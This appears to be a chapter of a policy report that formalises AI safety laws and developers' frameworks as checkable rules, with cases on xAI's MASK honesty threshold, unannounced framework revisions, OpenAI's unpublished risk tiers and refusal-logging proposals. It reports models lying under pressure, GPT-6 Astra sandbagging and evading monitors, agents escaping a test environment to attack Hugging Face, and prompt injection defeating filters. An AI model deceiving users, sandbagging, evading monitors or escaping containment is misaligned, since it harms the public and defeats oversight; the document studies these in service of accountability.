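California's law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, explains that a developer counts as large if its revenue in the previous calendar year was also above $500 million. Every covered developer must report incidents, provide a basic report at release and be honest about catastrophic risk. The remaining duties apply only to large developers.

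Under California's SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. This turns the framework's promises into legal duties, but they remain as vague as the developer wrote them. If a promise contains a number, a monitor can use a log to check it. The monitor must first identify which document the law covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of the policy is not necessarily a breach of the law.

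The formulas below leave out the ∀ signs, but each one applies to every developer d, model m, framework version v, incident i, statement x and time t.

| Duty | Predicate | Entries needed | Judgment term | Verdict available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | `Large(d, t) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ Framework(d, s))` | Publication; training compute; revenue | Whether the text adequately covers each required topic | Satisfied or violated on existence, undetermined on content |
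| Review it every year | `(Framework(d, t) ∨ Review(d, t)) → ∃u (t < u ≤ t + 1 year ∧ Review(d, u))` | Signed review | Whether an update was "appropriate" | Satisfied or violated with a complete log, otherwise usually undetermined |
| Publish and justify changes | `Change(v, t) ∧ Material(v) → ∃u (t ≤ u ≤ t + 30 days ∧ Text(v, u) ∧ Reasons(v, u))` | Both versions; justification | "Material" | Satisfied or violated once someone has classified the change |
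| Report at release | `Release(m, t) ∧ (New(m) ∨ Modified(m)) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ Report(m, s))` | Release; report with its required fields | "Substantially" modified | Satisfied or violated for a clearly new model |
| Report critical incidents | `Discovered(i, t) ∧ Critical(i) → ∃u (t ≤ u ≤ t + 15 days ∧ Sent(i, u))` | First alert; finding; receipt from the state | "Discovering", "critical" | Undetermined without the private entries |
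| Summarise risks from internal use | `Assessed(d, t) → ∃u (t ≤ u ≤ t + 3 months ∧ Summary(d, u))` | Assessment; agreed schedule; receipt | "Reasonable" schedule | Undetermined without the private entries |
| Make no false statements | `Statement(x, t) → ¬Misleading(x)` | Statement; the entries it describes | "Materially false or misleading" | Usually undetermined |

The annual review requirement can be read in two ways. If "once per year" means once in each calendar year, a developer could review its framework in January 2026 and again in December 2027, almost two years apart. The formula uses the stricter reading, which allows no more than a year between reviews. The law is less than a year old, so few developers can have missed the deadline yet under either reading. If a review led to no change, there would be no public record of it unless the developer logged it.

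The rule on changes depends on when the developer "makes" the change. If the 30 days start when the new text appears on the company's website, the developer has published it on time by definition, and only the justification can be late. If they start when executives approve the new text, the developer could break the rule by following unpublished terms for more than 30 days, and only its own entries could show this.

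The release report is the easiest duty to check from outside, because both the release and the report are public. Every covered developer's report must give facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a presence rule can check that these are included. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. A program can confirm that these summaries exist, but not whether they are fair.

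The internal-use duty is to send a summary of "any assessment", so, read literally, a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. The developer may also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by notifying the California Office of Emergency Services in writing, and a monitor that hasn't seen that notice can't calculate the due date.

The ban on false statements requires more judgment than any of the other duties, and it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A log can still help an investigator find statements to question. For example, a spokesperson might say that a company tested a model before releasing it, when the first evaluation entry is from a week after the release. The entries alone would not prove the statement false, because the company might have tested the model on time and logged the test late.

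### The same incident under three laws

Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the 15 days to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories 2 days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

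Suppose someone steals Heron's weights and uses them in an attack that injures several people. The developer's security software raises an alert on 1 February 2027. On 12 February, the company's engineers confirm the theft and its link to the attack, and on 20 February the company reports the incident.

| Rules | Limit | Due date counted from the alert | Due date counted from the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
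| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 16 February: violated | 27 February: satisfied |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 4 February: violated | 15 February: violated |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 6 February: violated | 17 February: violated |

The 11 days between alert and confirmation are longer than New York's whole limit. A short deadline can therefore seem stricter than it is if the company decides when the period begins. The log should record the first alert as well as the final finding, so that a regulator can see how long the company took to reach that finding.

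The laws also have different triggers. California treats unauthorised access to the weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, while the EU Code covers the theft itself. If nobody had been hurt, the developer would still have had to report to the EU within five days, but might not have had to report to California.

After its first report, a company that has signed the Code must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The company also dates the resolution itself, though a later date means it must send more updates. The Code also requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months and to send each framework update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A program can't count business days without a list of holidays. For an update on 23 December 2026, the deadline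 would be 31 December if only Christmas Day were a holiday, and 8 January if the office closed from 24 December to 1 January.

Enforcement has barely begun. Kodama and Chen date the start of EU Code enforcement to August 2026. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Critics have accused OpenAI of breaking the law, but no fine appears to be public as of early December 2026.

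California also has to settle how parts of the law will work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists open choices such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. It describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy, in which companies disclose their practices and government bodies verify the disclosures. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar legal frameworks. Two of the judgment terms in the table would be much easier to apply if California specified when an incident counts as discovered and which changes count as material.

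### Changes that developers did not announce

Outsiders can already use published documents alone to compare a new version of a framework with the old one and with the developer's account of what changed. *Silent Revision* did this for the twelve developers with published frameworks. The study collected 43 versions, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label, and stored a hash of each. It traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had at least two labelled versions.

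Part of the work is purely mechanical. If h and k are the hashes of the public file for version v at two different times, they should be equal:

`∀v ∀s ∀t ∀h ∀k: Text(v, s, h) ∧ Text(v, t, k) → h = k`

Developers had broken this rule nine times by changing the text under the same web address or version label. Two of those changes materially altered a commitment, but the hashes could not show which changes were material.

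For the rest, someone had to read the documents. The study counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. It then asked whether a reader of the developer's changelog or announcement would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change was silent if the account did not mention it at all, and partially announced if the account named the commitment or its general class but not how it had changed. With S, P and M for the numbers of silent, partially announced and material changes, the study calculated two rates:

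`strict rate = (S + P) / M`

`lenient rate = S / M`

Eight of the pairs came with an account from the developer, and these contained 392 material changes. Of those changes, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, was 30%. When the study counted changed sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%, so the result depends partly on how finely one divides the text.

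Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The study does not infer that anyone meant to hide changes, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe new measures.

Anthropic made 86 material changes between version 2.2 and version 3.0. It explained at length in its announcement why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but 58 of the changes were silent by the strict measure. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines, which mark every alteration to the text, for its smaller revisions since version 2.2. The study checked one redline and found that it marked all five material changes, two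 of which were silent in the accompanying changelog and version history.

SB 53 does not appear to have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but these are too few pairs to establish a trend. The law requires developers to justify a revision, but they can do so in general terms without listing what they changed. *Silent Revision* proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A monitor could then check that the list exists, and a reader could compare it with the two texts.

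The study also found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which contained 44 material changes by the study's definition. By then SB 53 required a published justification within 30 days of a material modification. The study does not conclude that xAI broke the law, although the case looks like a candidate for the verdict "violated". The statute does not define "material modification", and it applies the term to the framework as a whole, while the study's definition applies to single commitments.

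The judgments in *Silent Revision* are less reliable than its hashes. Its author designed the coding rules and used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with the study on which changes were material, but only moderately on which ones the developer had announced. Their agreement scores on the second question were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced, which affects the strict rate much more than the lenient one. The study's documents and coding sheets are public, so readers can check the classifications against the texts.

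Several of the changes removed a number. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had been "substantially accelerating" progress relative to 2020–2024 rates (for example, doubling it). The next version kept the phrase "substantially accelerating" but dropped the example and the years, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

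## A numerical limit: xAI's honesty threshold

A monitor can compare two numbers, but it can't apply words such as "material" or "acceptable". xAI, which makes the Grok models, set two numerical limits in its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025). It made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK and an answer rate below 5% on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Six days later, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% in a model card.

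### What MASK measures

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model lies under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure. Testers put the model in a scenario that gives it an incentive to lie, and record its answer. They then use a separate scenario to establish what the model believes, and compare that belief with the answer.

Suppose a company has recalled a heater and instructs a model to reassure customers. The model tells them the heater is safe, but whenever testers ask it neutrally, it answers that the company recalled the heater. Its claim to customers counts as a lie. Declining to comment would not have counted, because a lie requires an explicit contradiction. If the model's neutral answers had varied, nothing it wrote to customers could count as a lie, because it would have had no consistent belief to contradict.

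`dishonesty rate = questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief / all questions`

Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 0.43, or an honesty score of 0.57. The rate's denominator includes questions on which the model has no consistent belief. A model with consistent beliefs on only 400 of the 1,000 questions therefore can't have a dishonesty rate above 0.40, and it would stay within xAI's limit however often it lied.

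The threshold rule, tied to release so that a missing test counts as a failure, is:

`∀m ∀t: Release(m, t) → ∃s ∃x (s < t ∧ Mask(m, s, x) ∧ x < 0.5)`

The rule for restricted questions has the same form, with the answer rate in place of x and 0.05 in place of 0.5. The framework refers to "maintaining" these rates, which suggests that they should also stay below the limits after release, but neither formula includes this.

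### The scores on xAI's own cards

The figures below come from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), Grok 4.1 card and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Date of card | Mode | Dishonesty rate | Verdict on this mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | Reasoning | 71.9% | Violated |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | Reasoning | 0.47 | Satisfied |
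| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | No reasoning | 0.63 | Violated |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Reasoning | 0.49 | Satisfied |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | No reasoning | 0.46 | Satisfied |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Single agent | 0.27 | Satisfied |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Several agents | None reported | Undetermined |

Second-hand figures can reverse these verdicts. LLM Stats' *MASK*, a public leaderboard, lists the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 at 0.510 on a page that describes lower dishonesty rates as better. That number is the honesty score, which is 1 minus the dishonesty rate of 0.49. A monitor that mistook it for the dishonesty rate would report a violation.

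Units can also cause errors. In one table of the coding model's card, xAI gives one answer rate as 0.00 and another as 17.0, which must be a percentage. A later card reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, which a program would read as a breach if it dropped the percent sign. A log entry should therefore have a field labelled "dishonesty" that accepts only a fraction between 0 and 1.

Grok 4.1's 0.49 is also too close to the 0.5 limit to show reliably that the model is below it. If the questions are a random sample of all possible questions, the margin of error is about 0.03 in either direction, so a second sample could easily have put the model above the limit. The verdict on the recorded number is still "satisfied".

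Only the Grok 4.1 card has usable figures for the limit on restricted questions. In xAI's tests, the filter in front of the model missed 3% of restricted biology questions and, to two decimal places, none of the chemistry questions. The model can answer only the questions that get past the filter, and it may refuse some of those, so the answer rate can't be higher than the filter's miss rate. The model therefore met the 5% limit if xAI used the set of questions that the framework refers to. When the testers added a prompt injection, text designed to trick the system, the filter missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The answer rate under attack could therefore be above or below 5%, and the framework doesn't specify whether the limit covers attacks.

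The cards for the coding model and Grok 4 Fast give no rate for restricted questions. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI writes only that its filter refuses "almost all direct requests" of this kind. The verdict is undetermined for all three models.

### Why xAI released the coding model

Grok Code Fast 1 is a model for writing software. In its model card, xAI acknowledges that the model's dishonesty rate exceeds Grok 4's, but doesn't mention the limit of 1 in 2. xAI suggests that the model's safety training may be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer every query that doesn't show clear intent to do certain prohibited things. It concludes that the result does not "currently pose serious concerns", because few people are likely to use a coding model as a general assistant. It also found the model less capable than Grok 4 in areas that could help with weapons or hacking.

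These are sensible points in a risk assessment, but the limit has no exception for coding models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post that appeared about two weeks after the framework, makes this objection, saying the limit applies "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". The post also questions why anyone worried about losing control of AI would leave out coding agents. The card itself weakens the argument about use by noting that people can use the model for general chat through xAI's programming interface.

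The framework does contain a way out, which the card doesn't invoke. Near the end, xAI allows that for some types of release the expected benefits may "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". If Passed(m, t) means that model m had a score below 0.5 before time t, the rule becomes:

`∀m ∀t: Release(m, t) → Passed(m, t) ∨ Outweighs(m, t)`

For the coding model, Passed is false, so the verdict depends on Outweighs, which a person has to judge. The exception therefore changes the verdict from "violated" to "undetermined". xAI could have kept the rule testable by requiring a signed entry, before release, stating that it was using the exception and why. If a complete log contained no such entry, the verdict would again be "violated".

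The release date is also unclear. xAI wrote in its announcement that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic" and had since deployed several new checkpoints in response to feedback. The MASK score is for the final checkpoint. If the quiet release counted as deployment, the earlier checkpoints also needed scores, which the card does not include.

### What the rule left open

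A numerical rule has to specify which mode of the model it covers. Grok 4 Fast passes if the rule covers only its reasoning mode and fails if it covers every mode on offer. If the rule used an average weighted by use, with p as the share of answers given without reasoning, the model would pass as long as:

`0.47(1 − p) + 0.63p < 0.5`

That holds if p is below about 19%, a figure outsiders don't have. Testing only the mode that seems riskier wouldn't be safe either. Reasoning went with less dishonesty in Grok 4 Fast and slightly more in Grok 4.1. The stricter rule names each mode c separately:

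`∀m ∀c ∀t: Release(m, c, t) → ∃s ∃x (s < t ∧ Mask(m, c, s, x) ∧ x < 0.5)`

The model's standing instructions matter as much as its mode. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, Grok 4 Fast's rates fell to 0.21 with reasoning and 0.54 without. The card says in one place that xAI put this safeguard into the model and in another that the deployed instructions don't include it. Logging a hash of the settings file, as suggested for Deep Think, would show whether testers and customers had the same instructions.

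Grok 4.20 can run as several cooperating agents, but xAI reports no MASK score for that mode because the test overrides the system's instructions and so interferes with those given to each agent. A rule that covers every mode needs to specify whether the developer must find a substitute test or hold back the mode when the original test doesn't fit.

xAI also changed the benchmark, using a "modified version" of MASK for Grok 4.20 without describing the modifications. It compares the result with a score of 0.43 for Grok 4, the same figure it had published five months earlier in a card that mentions no modification. The comparison may therefore mix two versions of the test.

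By July 2026, xAI was using MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67%. There is a good argument for the change, since an actor who speaks a scripted line isn't lying. But a person or grading program has to judge when role-play is obvious, and a monitor sees only the resulting number. None of the cards gives one model's score on both versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop from 27% to 0.67% came from the model and how much from the grading. A rule could name the hashes of the question set and the grading program, and require scores on both versions for the first release after a change.

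xAI ran these honesty tests itself, and its own testing has had errors. The Grok 4.1 card admits that earlier cards had reported refusal rates from English prompts only, although the test covers several languages. The 14 July card for Grok 4.5 describes scores on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge as results with safeguards in place. In a later version, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company describes the same scores as results without safeguards. At least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

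Outsiders could run MASK through xAI's programming interface because its questions are public, but they could not run the restricted questions, which belong to an internal benchmark. They also could not establish from the July card that testing came before release, because the card is dated six days after the 8 July launch of Grok 4.5 reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### A score that changes after release

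xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 bears the date 12 August. Five days later, the company revised it and corrected the results of four evaluations, including MASK. The card now gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, and the list of changes doesn't include the earlier figure. An append-only log would have kept both.

Such a correction matters most when the score is near a limit. Suppose Heron's developer recorded a MASK score of 0.44 before releasing the model on 17 April, then found a grading error on 22 April and corrected the score to 0.53. The log still satisfies the original rule, because it contains a score below 0.5 from before the release. This result is fair to the developer, which had a passing score when it released Heron, but misleading about the model, because the corrected score is above the limit.

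A second rule could deal with the model. For example, the developer might have 14 days after a failing correction to withdraw it:

`∀m ∀t ∀x: Correction(m, t, x) ∧ x ≥ 0.5 → ∃u (t ≤ u ≤ t + 14 days ∧ Withdrawal(m, u))`

This would also give the word "maintaining" some practical meaning. But it would give a developer a reason not to look for errors in a passing score, so it would work best if someone else could rerun the test.

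### Whether the number measured the danger

xAI uses MASK because a tendency to deceive might make it more likely that people lose control of an AI system. The critical post, in its later copy on the AI Lab Watch site, replies that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI causing a disaster in pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also notes that xAI had not replied to the criticism.

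The cards partly support the critics. xAI explains the scores mostly in terms of obedience. It says the coding model may have scored badly because xAI had trained it to answer nearly everything, and Grok 4.20 may have scored well because it follows instructions better. A few added sentences more than halved Grok 4 Fast's rate in its reasoning mode. The benchmark therefore seems to measure partly how a model weighs competing instructions. A model with dangerous goals might also recognise the test and answer honestly, and xAI accepts in its framework that a system may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

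Other risks can also grow while the dishonesty rate falls. Between the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 and the single-agent mode of Grok 4.20, the dishonesty rate fell from 0.49 to 0.27, while the share of malicious tasks that the model went along with on the AgentHarm benchmark rose from 14% to 30%. On AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent, the attackers' success rate rose from 5% to 33%. The framework set no limit on either measure.

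The honesty limit was loose. A model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still pass, and the framework doesn't explain why xAI chose one half. The limit on restricted questions is closer to a real danger, because it concerns help with biological and chemical weapons, but xAI published the least evidence about it. Still, because the honesty limit was a specific number, outsiders could compare it with the result within a week, which they could not have done with a promise to keep dishonesty "low".

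### How long the limits lasted

In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to publish an updated framework within three months. It published the August version, which contained the two limits, six months after the draft. On 30 December, xAI (2025) issued a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that kept both limits word for word, along with the exception for benefits. SB 53 required the company to follow this framework from January. xAI released Grok 4.20 under this version, and the model met the honesty limit in the one mode that xAI tested.

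The next version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, contains neither limit and doesn't mention MASK. Instead, xAI (2026) promises to proceed with a model only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable, and describes the final decision as "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The document refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures for them. xAI nevertheless states in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds on dangerous knowledge. A monitor can read the model's score of 67.4% on a virology test, but has no published limit to compare it with.

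The new version is stricter in some ways. It drops the exception for benefits, requires evaluation before public release (an order rule), and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year (a deadline rule). A reviewer could use a log to check both rules, but not to check the finding that the risks are acceptable, which the log could only record.

The two limits lasted a little over ten months, about six of them under SB 53. xAI's documents don't explain why it removed them. Revisions also removed Anthropic's 1% figure and Google DeepMind's example of doubled research speed. These cases show that a developer can end a test by publishing a new framework, even where the law requires it to follow the current one. They are too few to show that developers drop numbers faster than other promises.

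Outsiders can keep applying a limit after the developer drops it, if the developer still publishes the scores. According to xAI's July card, Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1% of dangerous biology questions and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry questions. Both figures would have met the old limit of 5% if xAI's new sets of questions are as hard as the old one. But if a later model exceeded 5%, xAI would no longer be breaking a published promise.

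## A missing record: the risk tiers OpenAI did not publish

Outsiders could check xAI's honesty limit because xAI published the score. In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had questioned Google about Deep Think, accused OpenAI of leaving required ratings out of its reports. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, with GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). None of these models' system cards (OpenAI's name for model cards) gave a risk tier.

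The tiers come from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May. It covers four risk categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Tier 1 is the lowest and tier 3 the highest.

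OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its approach is based on its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra's cyber abilities Critical, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control.

### Three cards, twelve missing values

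The allegation rests on a presence rule. Let C be the set of system cards that OpenAI has published since 28 May, and K the four categories. With ∈ for "belongs to", the rule is:

`∀c ∈ C ∀k ∈ K ∃n ∈ {1, 2, 3}: Tier(c, k, n)`

None of the three cards lists a tier in any of the four categories, so twelve values are missing and the verdict is "violated". The test requires only the cards, and no one has disputed the result.

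The rule should also set a date, because OpenAI edits its cards after release and could otherwise add the tiers at any time. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists six changes up to 29 September, including corrected health scores and new appendices, but none adds tiers.

OpenAI does not appear to have changed its practice since. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, assesses two newer models in the three categories of the Preparedness Framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A monitor that searched for the word "tier" could wrongly conclude that the practice had changed, because EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) uses the word for a Preparedness rating.

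As of early December, California does not appear to have acted on the missing tiers, though it has sued OpenAI over a different matter. The suit follows an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint does accuse OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", but in a passage about monitoring and secure test environments. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified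 (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

### Whether every model needs a tier

The formula assumes that OpenAI promised a tier for every model in every category. Forlini describes the framework that way, but OpenAI's wording is looser.

The rule as written requires a manipulation tier, which no card could have reported because the framework doesn't define any. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. K should therefore contain only the other three categories, which leaves nine missing values.

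Two passages leave it unclear whether OpenAI has risk tiers for those three categories. In its section on risk analysis, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But in the next section, on deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, it says without that qualification that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".

On a strict reading, the second passage requires a tier for every model. OpenAI has to accept the remaining risk before it deploys a model, and it would be hard to review the tiers without deciding which one the model is in. OpenAI also promises in the framework to run tests before deployment to help detect whether a model has reached a new tier. For cyber offense and CBRN, tier 1 includes models that offer little more than a search engine, so every model fits in some tier.

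On a looser reading, the words "where appropriate and practicable" apply throughout, and reviewing the tiers may only mean consulting their definitions. OpenAI also has reasons to be cautious. It calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those about AI self-improvement, and notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting.

The strict reading fits the text better. A qualification about how OpenAI estimates risks does not cancel a separate promise about how it decides to accept them. "Exploratory" means that the definitions may change, but it does not allow OpenAI to ignore them in the meantime. The framework also lists loss of control among the risks that OpenAI currently estimates. OpenAI therefore seems to have promised to assess every covered model against the tiers in three categories. It has some room to argue that a particular tier was impracticable,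 most plausibly for loss of control.

### Whether OpenAI has to publish the tier

The section on model reporting is less helpful to the Midas Project. OpenAI writes that it documents the "results" of its risk assessment in a model report. It treats this report as the transparency report that SB 53 requires at release. It also promises to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting".

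SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarize assessments of whether a model has reached a new tier. Arguably, the tier is the main result of such an assessment, and a summary without it is a poor one. However, neither "results" nor "details" has to include a tier, so a report with test scores, a description of safeguards and a finding that the risk is acceptable would arguably be enough. The phrase "or in other reporting" also means that a tier missing from the card could be in another document.

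On balance, the framework requires OpenAI to publish what it found, but doesn't clearly require it to publish the tier. The verdict on the three cards changes accordingly:

| What the framework requires | What the monitor needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A published tier for every model in three categories | The public documents | Violated |
| A tier for every model, which OpenAI may keep to itself | OpenAI's internal records | Undetermined |
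| A tier only where appropriate and practicable | Internal records and someone to judge the exception | Undetermined |

The missing tier hardly matters for cyber offense, because OpenAI's description of Astra's Critical rating is so close to the definition of tier 3 that readers can infer the tier. They can't do this for loss of control. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Tier 2 describes a model that can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A published tier would have shown whether OpenAI thought its findings met that description.

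### Four explanations for one gap

Suppose that OpenAI kept a log like Heron's and that it contained no loss-of-control tier for Astra. The gap could have any of four explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Breach of the framework, if every model needs a tier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not do the step | Nobody compared Astra with the tiers | Yes |
| OpenAI did it but did not record it | A committee agreed on tier 2 in a meeting, and nobody wrote it down | Yes, because OpenAI promises to document its results |
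| OpenAI recorded it but did not disclose it | An internal report places Astra in tier 2 | Only if the tier itself has to be public |
| The step was not required | OpenAI found the tier impracticable for this model | No, if the exception applies |

The public card would look the same in all four cases. OpenAI's statements to Fortune are compatible with any of them.

Two kinds of log entry would help explain a missing tier. If OpenAI logged the hash of its internal report before release, outsiders would know that a report existed. If it decided that a tier was not required, it could log a signed statement with its reason. Someone would still have to judge the reason, but the statement would show that OpenAI had considered the question.

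Telling a step that nobody did from one that nobody recorded is much harder. Even an investigator with full access might have only the memories of the people involved to rely on, as with the Dreyer Foundation's payment without a logged approval. The rule can avoid this problem by requiring the developer to record the step as well as do it. This is a fair demand on a developer with a few major releases a year, because writing down a tier takes a few minutes.

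### Pairing rules

In all of these cases, a monitor first has to know that an entry should exist. A pairing rule makes this possible by requiring exactly one closing entry for every opening entry. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) uses such a rule in a proposed internet standard for logging when AI systems refuse requests. The proposal builds on the log service that Birkholz and colleagues describe. Kamimura was responding to a January 2026 incident in which xAI's Grok generated millions of harmful images. The company claimed its moderation was working, but outsiders could not check whether Grok had refused any requests.

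Under the proposal, an AI system logs an attempt when a request arrives, with a hash of the request instead of its text. It then logs one outcome, which is a refusal, a generated answer or an error. If Outcome(o, a) means that entry o closes attempt a, and ∃! means "there is exactly one", the rule is:

`∀a: Attempt(a) → ∃!o Outcome(o, a)`

The system has to log each attempt before it runs any safety check. Otherwise it could leave requests out of the log depending on the result. An attempt without an outcome means the logging is incomplete or the request is still in progress. An outcome without an attempt suggests a fabricated entry or a logging failure, and two outcomes for one attempt mean the data are corrupt.

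Kamimura also states the rule as an equation, in which the number of attempts equals the total number of refusals, answers and errors. But if a log has three attempts, with two outcomes for the first, none for the second and one for the third, the totals match even though the first two attempts break the rule. The monitor therefore has to trace each outcome to its attempt, which the proposal also requires.

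The proposal says outcomes should follow "promptly" but sets no fixed time limit. Without a limit such as 24 hours, a missing outcome can't break the rule, just as a missing report can't break a promise to report "eventually". A second outcome breaks the rule immediately, with or without a time limit.

### Evaluations that nobody reports

The same idea would work for safety evaluations. A developer would log the start of each evaluation e, with the hash of the model and the name of the test, before anyone knew the result. Within 60 days, it would have to log one closing entry, containing either the result or a reason for abandoning the evaluation:

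`∀e ∀s: Start(e, s) → ∃!u (s < u ≤ s + 60 days ∧ Close(e, u))`

If the developer dropped an evaluation because the early results looked bad, the start entry would remain open and the verdict would become "violated" on day 61. The rule also helps catch a developer who fails a test four times and reports only the fifth attempt, because each failed attempt would need its own closing entry. The developer could mark the failed attempts as "abandoned", but outsiders could still count them and read the reasons.

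A recent outside evaluation shows why the definition of a single evaluation matters. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before release. With system-level filters off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request.

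If the whole exercise counted as one evaluation, it would start on 26 October and close on 13 November, and the closing entry could report the good result and leave out the first variant's poor one. If each variant had its own start entry, the poor result would need a closing entry too. SecureBio published both results, but the rule should also work when a tester is less open.

For the tiers, the release could be the opening entry. Each release would open three assessments, and each would have to close with a tier or a signed reason for not giving one. The releases of GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra would have opened nine assessments. A developer can't hide these opening entries, because the public can see that the model is available.

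### Work that never enters the log

Most openings are not public, and a pairing rule can't detect a request that bypasses the log, as Kamimura acknowledges. Preventing such bypasses would take something outside the log, such as hardware that attests to what the system did.

With evaluations, a developer could run an informal trial first and log the start of the official evaluation only if the trial went well. Every start entry would then have a closing entry, so the log would satisfy the rule. An outside tester can make this harder by signing the start entry when it receives the model, but only for the tests it runs itself. The developer's computing cluster could also write a start entry whenever someone loaded the test questions, although an employee could still try a few similar questions by hand.

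The attack on Hugging Face shows the same limit for incidents. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If the company's software logged an alert and staff ignored it, a rule requiring a finding for every alert would have revealed that this one had none. If nobody noticed the signs, the log had no entry for the rule to apply to. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

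## Rules that depend on the developer's own rating: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

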